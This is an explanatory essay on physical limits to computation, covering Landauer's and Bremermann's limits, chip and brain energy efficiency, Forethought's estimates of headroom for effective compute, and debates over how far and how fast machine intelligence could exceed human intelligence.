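He also argued that a much faster brain would overheat. Neurons fire at most about 1,000 times per second, while chips run at around a billion cycles per second. If each operation already uses close to the minimum energy, power rises in proportion to speed. An artificial brain that used 10 watts at a brain's natural speed would use 10 megawatts at a million times that speed, and if it were no bigger than a brain, its surface would be hotter than the Sun's.

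A commenter objected that Cannell's temperatures come from the formula for an object that cools only by radiating heat, whereas blood cools a brain and air or liquid cools a chip. Cannell answered that each unit of coolant can carry away only so much heat. Even if he is right, this limits only how much computing fits into a small space. Ten megawatts is an ordinary load for a data centre, and a machine drawing that much power could spread out its heat, though signals would take longer to travel between its parts.

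In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, the pseudonymous author DaemonicSigil (2023) disputed all three reasons for the higher energy requirement. DaemonicSigil argued that a reliable bit needs a large energy while it is stored, but that the computer can recover all but about kT ln 2 of it when the bit is erased. Nothing in physics requires analog multiplication, and a digital multiplier that discards two 8-bit inputs has to erase at most 16 bits, which takes less than 0.32 eV. Moving a bit has no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using any.

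Cannell replied in the comments that he had meant conventional, irreversible computers, which include the brain and are the only kind people know how to build at scale. When another commenter complained that "thermodynamic limits" suggests something much stronger, Cannell agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation". He maintained that Yudkowsky must have meant conventional computers too, because the length of a nerve fibre would hardly matter in a machine that recovered its signalling energy. On 27 April 2023 he published a partial rewrite, *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*.

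DaemonicSigil is right about the physics. Cannell still maintained that kT ln 2 applies only to infinitely slow erasure with a 50% chance of error. The first condition is correct, as Proesmans and colleagues' result implies, but the second is not. In an experiment like Bérut's, a higher barrier makes the bit more reliable, and an experimenter who raises and lowers it slowly enough recovers the energy spent on raising it. Cannell's engineering argument is stronger, because brains and commercial chips do throw this energy away. His wiring limit is the weakest of the three, even in practice. Another commenter cited a thesis by Nicolas Andrade that describes a path to optical links using about 6,000 eV per bit. By Cannell's figures, such links would use less energy than any wire longer than 6 to 60 micrometres.

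The two numbers conflict less than they seem to. Cannell's minimum of 6,000 eV for one synaptic operation is more than 300,000 times Landauer's limit for one bit, which is close to Yudkowsky's figure of half a million. Cannell treated that energy as necessary for the operation, while Yudkowsky treated it as waste. A designer free to use digital arithmetic and recover energy could avoid most of it.

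### How far chips are above the limit

Reilly and Lloyd estimate that a 5-nanometre transistor, a type used in recent commercial chips, turns about 10^-16 joules into heat per operation. This is about 35,000 times Landauer's limit at room temperature (between four and five orders of magnitude). Cannell started from a similar figure, a few hundred electrons per switch at about one volt, but put the graphics processors (GPUs) that run most AI within one or two orders of magnitude of their limit. His limit was the energy of a reliable switch, 1 eV, plus that of its wiring, which is much higher than Landauer's limit of kT ln 2.

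The energy per FLOP is higher still, because one FLOP takes thousands of switches. Nvidia's V100, a GPU from 2017, performs about 10^14 FLOP per second on 300 watts. That is 3×10^-12 joules per FLOP, about a billion times Landauer's limit. Newer chips use less. By Carlsmith's central estimate, the brain uses 2×10^-14 joules for the equivalent of a FLOP, 150 times less than the V100, but his range runs from about the same as the V100 to 15,000 times less.

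Estimates of the energy needed for a single 8-bit multiplication depend heavily on the assumptions. The rows for 3,000 transistors, a typical number for an 8-bit digital multiplier, are based on the assumption that each transistor switches once.

| What the multiplication is assumed to require | Energy (eV) | Multiple of Landauer's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing the two inputs at Landauer's limit | 0.3 | 16 |
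| Erasing 512 bits, as an efficient present design does, at Landauer's limit | 9 | 512 |
| Switching 3,000 transistors at 1 eV each | 3,000 | 170,000 |
| Averaging over 100,000 particles in an analog device | 6,000 | 330,000 |
| Switching 3,000 transistors at 10^-16 joules each | 2 million | 100 million |

None of these rows includes the energy used to fetch the numbers from memory, which can exceed the energy used for the arithmetic. Cannell calculated that a GPU simulating a brain-sized network would have to read about 10^15 bits of connection strengths from memory chips about three centimetres away. Each full reading would take about 3,000 joules, so a hundred readings per second would take 300 kilowatts. The brain avoids this energy use by storing each strength in the synapse that uses it.

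Better conventional transistors could at most cut the energy of a multiplication from the last row of the table to the third, a drop of nearly three orders of magnitude, and they may well stop short of that. Carlsmith, citing industry projections from 2015, reported that engineers expected conventional chips to level off at 10^3 to 10^5 times Landauer's limit per bit erased, and the 5-nanometre transistor is already within that range. Using less energy than the third row would require recovering the energy used each time a transistor switches, as Ice River begins to do. Using less than the first would also require keeping the inputs.

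## From room for computation to room for intelligence

The argument that these physical limits leave room for machines far more intelligent than people has four premises:

1. The human brain performs a finite amount of computation.
2. Physics permits far more.
3. Machines can get much of the way to what physics permits.
4. More computation, well used, gives more intelligence.

The modest conclusion, that minds well above ours are possible, requires only some room for computation above the brain's level, some of it within reach, and some benefit from using it. The strong conclusion, that the gap is vast and machines could cross it quickly, requires a great deal of room and large returns from using it. It also requires a claim about speed, which none of the premises contains.

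### Who cites which limit

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the AI theorist Marcus Hutter cites both Bremermann and Lloyd, whose limits probably make a strict "singularity", where some quantity becomes infinite in finite time, physically impossible. But he thinks today's computers are so far from the limits that this hardly matters. Turning the Earth into "computronium", the best possible computer per unit of matter, would change the world enough to count as a reasonable approximation to a singularity.

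Ray Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), relied on Lloyd's ultimate laptop. Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), used Landauer's limit to estimate how much computing a civilization could run on the output of stars. At room temperature, the Sun's 4×10^26 watts would be enough for about 10^47 erasures per second. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in the online supplement to their 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, argue from the speed of existing transistors and use none of these ceilings.

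Sceptics cite the limits too. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) quotes Roman Yampolskiy, who lists Bremermann, Bekenstein and Lloyd among those who have shown that all future hardware will be subject to strict limits. Yampolskiy suspects that software will be the bigger obstacle.

Jürgen Schmidhuber comes closest to Bremermann's own use of the limit. In *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* he describes a program that solves a series of problems by testing candidate programs and reusing code from its earlier solutions. He gives the physical limit on its speed as 10^51 operations per second per kilogram and calls this Bremermann's limit, though the number comes from Lloyd. At that rate, a machine with the mass of the Sun might find a solution within a minute if it needs 200 bits of new code and takes 10^20 steps to run. If the solution needed 300 bits of new code instead, the search would take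 about 10^21 years.

*Ultimate Intelligence Part II* (2015) draws a similar lesson from Lloyd's estimate that the whole universe has performed at most 10^120 operations. Even at one operation per candidate, a blind search of that size could cover only programs of up to about 400 bits, or 50 characters of text, so a learner has to build on what it already knows. Both works treat the physical ceiling as a reason to care about how a machine uses its computation, and the fourth premise is weakest on this point.

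### The brain against each ceiling

The table compares Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, 10^15 FLOP per second, with each ceiling. The last row allows ten erasures per FLOP. The other rows treat a bit or an operation as if it were a FLOP.

| Ceiling | Maximum rate | Headroom above the brain (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|
| Ultimate laptop, one kilogram | 5.4×10^50 operations per second | 36 |
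| Bremermann's limit, one kilogram | 1.36×10^50 bits per second | 35 |
| Lloyd's estimate for ordinary matter, one kilogram | 10^40 operations per second | 25 |
| Landauer's limit, 20 watts at body temperature | 7×10^20 FLOP per second | 6 |

The first three figures are too high by three or four orders of magnitude, because a FLOP on present hardware takes thousands of elementary operations. Carlsmith's main range for the brain is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second, so every row could be up to two orders of magnitude higher or lower. That makes little difference to a headroom of 35 orders, but the 6 in the last row could be anything from 4 to 8.

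The last row also assumes a power budget of 20 watts, which is what a brain uses but doesn't constrain machines. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) gives the efficiency of current chips as about 10^13 FLOP per joule. On 20 watts, such chips would run at a fifth of the brain's estimated rate. A data centre that supplied them with a gigawatt could perform 10^22 FLOP per second, ten million times the brain's rate. The modest conclusion therefore doesn't depend on Bremermann's limit, since existing technology already provides more computation than a brain does, though it uses far more energy.

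### Forethought's estimate of the reachable part

Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, estimated how far AI could progress before reaching effective physical limits. It measured this distance in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better software, so doubling an algorithm's efficiency counts the same as doubling the hardware. Forethought called the result a rough research note.

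For software, Forethought started from an estimate that a human's lifetime learning takes about 10^24 FLOP. It assumed that GPT-6, then a future OpenAI model, would take 10^29 FLOP to train, which is five orders of magnitude more. This assumed that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would be as large as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Human learning is itself far from optimal, because people spend little of their time on focused study and their brains evolved through blind search. Forethought added 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for this, for a total of 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

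The subtraction makes sense only if the finished model is about as capable as a person. Forethought instead said it assumed that each of GPT-6's computations is as useful as a human one, but in that case the model would already be as efficient as a human learner.

The estimate for chips comes from Landauer's limit. At ten erasures per FLOP, a joule allows at most 3×10^19 FLOP, about 6.5 orders of magnitude more than current chips achieve, which Forethought rounds to 6. Conventional chip technology can provide only about 2 of these. The rest would need hardware that uses almost no energy beyond the Landauer minimum. In the industry projections Carlsmith cited, conventional chips level off far short of that efficiency.

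Forethought treated energy as the limit on the number of chips. AI chips consumed 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's electricity, and that share could perhaps rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could increase the total energy supply about 3,000 times. Together, these increases would give AI chips about 300,000 times as much energy, or about 5 orders of magnitude more. Capturing all the Sun's light from space would add another 9 orders of magnitude.

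The software figure now needs revising. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. According to the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), that figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Replacing 10^29 with 10^26 shrinks the gap to human learning from five orders of magnitude to two, and the software range becomes 6 to 12, with a midpoint of 9.

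| Source of effective compute | Forethought, March 2025 | With 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 12 | 9 |
| Chip technology | 6 | 6 |
| Chip production, Earth's energy | 5 | 5 |
| Chip production, all the Sun's energy | 14 | 14 |
| Total with Earth's energy | 23 | 20 |
| Total with all the Sun's energy | 32 | 29 |

The revision changes the starting point but not the ceiling. On Forethought's assumptions, the best possible software could train a human-level mind with 10^14 to 10^20 FLOP, and current models are three orders of magnitude closer to this than the note supposed. The new figure is approximate, since many of the models used considerably less than 10^26 FLOP and the largest may have used more. Vladimir Nesov, commenting in the same thread, uses 3×10^26 for one of them, which would add half an order of magnitude. Current models also aren't equivalent to a person, so the true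 gap is smaller than two orders of magnitude where they are more capable and larger where they are less capable.

Kaplan's disclosure supports the third premise but lowers the estimate of headroom. He attributes the models' low training requirements to rapid progress in algorithms, which suggests that AI companies are in fact using up this headroom. The 4 to 10 orders of magnitude beyond human efficiency are still a guess, and with the new starting point they make up most of the software estimate.

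### The argument from transistor speed

In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare transistors that switch billions of times per second with neurons that fire at most a hundred times per second. They suppose that imitating one neural spike takes a thousand transistor operations, done one after another. At a billion operations per second, a machine could then imitate a million successive spikes per second, ten thousand times a neuron's maximum rate. A mind that fast would do a year's thinking in about 53 minutes.

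The argument concerns the number of steps that must happen one after another, not the total amount of computation. Yudkowsky and Soares think a thousand steps is generous because brains do most of their work in parallel. They concede that nobody knows how many transistors it takes to reproduce the process that determines whether a neuron fires, and that a brain with its rules built into the circuitry could not learn. Some neurons can fire about 1,000 times per second, and using that rate would reduce the advantage to a factor of a thousand.

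If the brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second and chips perform 10^13 FLOP per joule, the arithmetic alone for running a brain's worth of computation ten thousand times faster would draw a megawatt, which is affordable. Memory is a harder problem. By Cannell's figures, a GPU would use three gigawatts if it fetched a brain-sized network's connection strengths from separate memory chips a million times a second. Building the network into the circuitry would avoid most of this power use but would make the machine harder to change. Great speeds therefore look physically possible with existing transistors, but nobody has designed a whole mind that achieves them.

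### Black holes and godlike machines

In *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion*, Dan Roberts, a physicist and AI researcher, uses physical limits to argue against extreme ideas of what AI could do. He objects that people who imagine an AI with unlimited computing power are imagining a god. A real AI runs on hardware, and enough hardware in one place collapses into a black hole. The radius of a pile of servers grows with the cube root of their number, while the radius at which their mass would form a black hole grows in direct proportion to their number. The black hole radius overtakes the pile's radius at roughly 10^37 GPUs.

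This refutes the idea of unbounded computation, but the ceiling of 10^37 GPUs is 33 orders of magnitude above the about 10^4 used to train GPT-4. That many GPUs would weigh around 100 million times as much as the Sun. Such a high ceiling rules out almost nothing that anyone fears or hopes for. Roberts acknowledges that the limit probably doesn't matter in practice to people who think of AI as a technology, even a transformative one. He also doubts that physics would keep an AI from doing science, since people do it without GPUs.

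Roberts's economic limits are much tighter. He put the cost of a supercomputer for training the best models at about $100 million and supposed that the next generation would cost $1 billion. Five more tenfold increases would take the price to $100 trillion, about what the world produces in a year. Cheaper chips and better software could keep effective compute growing after spending levelled off.

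### Whether more computation means more intelligence

Toby Walsh, a computer scientist, objects that a dog will never beat a decent chess player, however fast it thinks. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists this among his reasons for thinking that an intelligence explosion is far from inevitable. Hutter accepts the point, since people are more intelligent than dogs but not faster. If a machine and its surroundings speed up by the same amount, only the pace of the machine's behaviour changes.

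The objection works against running the same mind faster, but it is weaker against using the extra computation to produce a different mind, for example by training a larger network or testing many designs. Many AI methods also give better answers when they run longer, though Hutter notes that in realistic learning problems they often stop improving before they reach the best answer. The fourth premise therefore depends on its condition that the computation is "well used".

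Recent models show how loosely computation and ability can be connected. Language models are first pretrained to predict text, and a model's "loss" measures how badly it predicts. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives figures from Kaplan's post for three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet. Their losses were nearly identical, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, because reinforcement learning can add abilities that the loss doesn't reflect. Conversely, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, estimates that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than from 2022 to 2025, with no equivalent acceleration in measured capabilities, and researchers disagree about why.

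### Tasks with a ceiling

Some tasks have a limit on how well they can be done. Nobody can play noughts and crosses better than a player who never loses. Hutter applies this idea to intelligence in general. A definition he helped to develop measures intelligence as an agent's average success across all possible environments, with simpler environments counting for more. Scores range from zero to one, and AIXI, an ideal agent that no computer can run, has the highest. Intelligence defined this way has an upper bound, however much computation is available. Hutter doubts that people are close to that bound but says he cannot rule it out.

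Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, predict in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting events such as elections. They think much of the remaining error in such forecasts is irreducible. If an election depends on chance events that haven't happened yet, the best available forecast may be close to 50%, and greater intelligence can't improve it.

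The forecasting platform Metaculus provides a test. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was about as small in spring 2026, but it had been 20 points a year earlier. Narayanan and Kapoor's view predicts a tie, but a tie would also occur while AI was overtaking people. The AI systems caught up quickly and did not pull ahead in the following season, which slightly favours a ceiling, but one further season is very little evidence. A clear and lasting AI lead would count against the prediction.

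*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, first written in 2016, accepts that prediction has real limits but argues that they hardly restrict AI in practice. An AI could still improve substantially on human pattern recognition and mental simulation of possible events. Even if human forecasters already predict as well as possible, many other tasks don't depend on predicting chance events. The Exponential Time Hypothesis stood for 27 years before AI models refuted it, so people were well short of what was possible in that part of mathematics.

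### Data and slow experiments

A lack of information can stop progress even when computing power is plentiful. Someone who tosses a coin of unknown bias 100 times can estimate its chance of heads only to within about five percentage points. Getting to within one point takes about 2,500 tosses, however thoroughly the first 100 are analysed. Hutter notes more generally that an agent which speeds up while the world around it does not has more time to think about each observation, but there may be a limit to what it can learn from so few observations.

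Experiments also take time. A trial that measures whether patients survive for five years takes five years, even if the researcher is a machine that does a year's thinking in under an hour. A better researcher can choose more informative experiments, run many at once, and replace some with simulations where the physics is well known. These remedies work well in some fields and poorly in others, so computation is likely to bring much faster progress in mathematics and software than in medicine. These limits don't weaken the modest conclusion, since people work with the same data and the same slow experiments.

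### How quickly machines could cross the gap

The classic argument for speed comes from Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the theory of machine learning. Suppose human researchers take two years to double the speed of computers, and machines equal to them then take over the research. The machines' first doubling also takes two years. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. However many doublings there are, the total never exceeds four years.

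A physical ceiling stops this series from going to infinity but barely slows it. Thirty-five orders of magnitude are about 116 doublings, and the first ten would take more than 99.9% of the total time. The pace depends mainly on whether each doubling takes the same amount of research as the one before.

Economic models of AI progress express this as a ratio, r, the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of the research effort behind it. If r is above 1, each improvement in AI researchers leads to a bigger one and progress accelerates even on fixed hardware, while below 1 it fades. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, examines a possible error in estimates of r. Some algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones. In his invented example, a technique improves efficiency by a factor of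 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP but by 4 at 10^25. Companies have been measuring their software while their hardware grew, so they may overstate what software could do alone. Davidson thinks the error is small, because companies probably compare models only a few months apart, and he asks them to publish the data that would settle it. However high r is now, it has to fall as software approaches its physical limit, and it could fall much sooner.

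Even very rapid progress in AI would not determine how soon the physical world changed. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), the research group Epoch AI finds it plausible that AI would improve very fast once it automated AI research. But it complains that forecasters then assume technologies such as molecular manufacturing would follow within a year or two, without asking how hard each one is to build. It proposes that researchers choose a technology, specify the number and ability of the AI workers, and estimate the time and resources they would need to build it. Epoch AI knows of only one public attempt, by Damon Binder, who designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour and found that its capacity could double in weeks.
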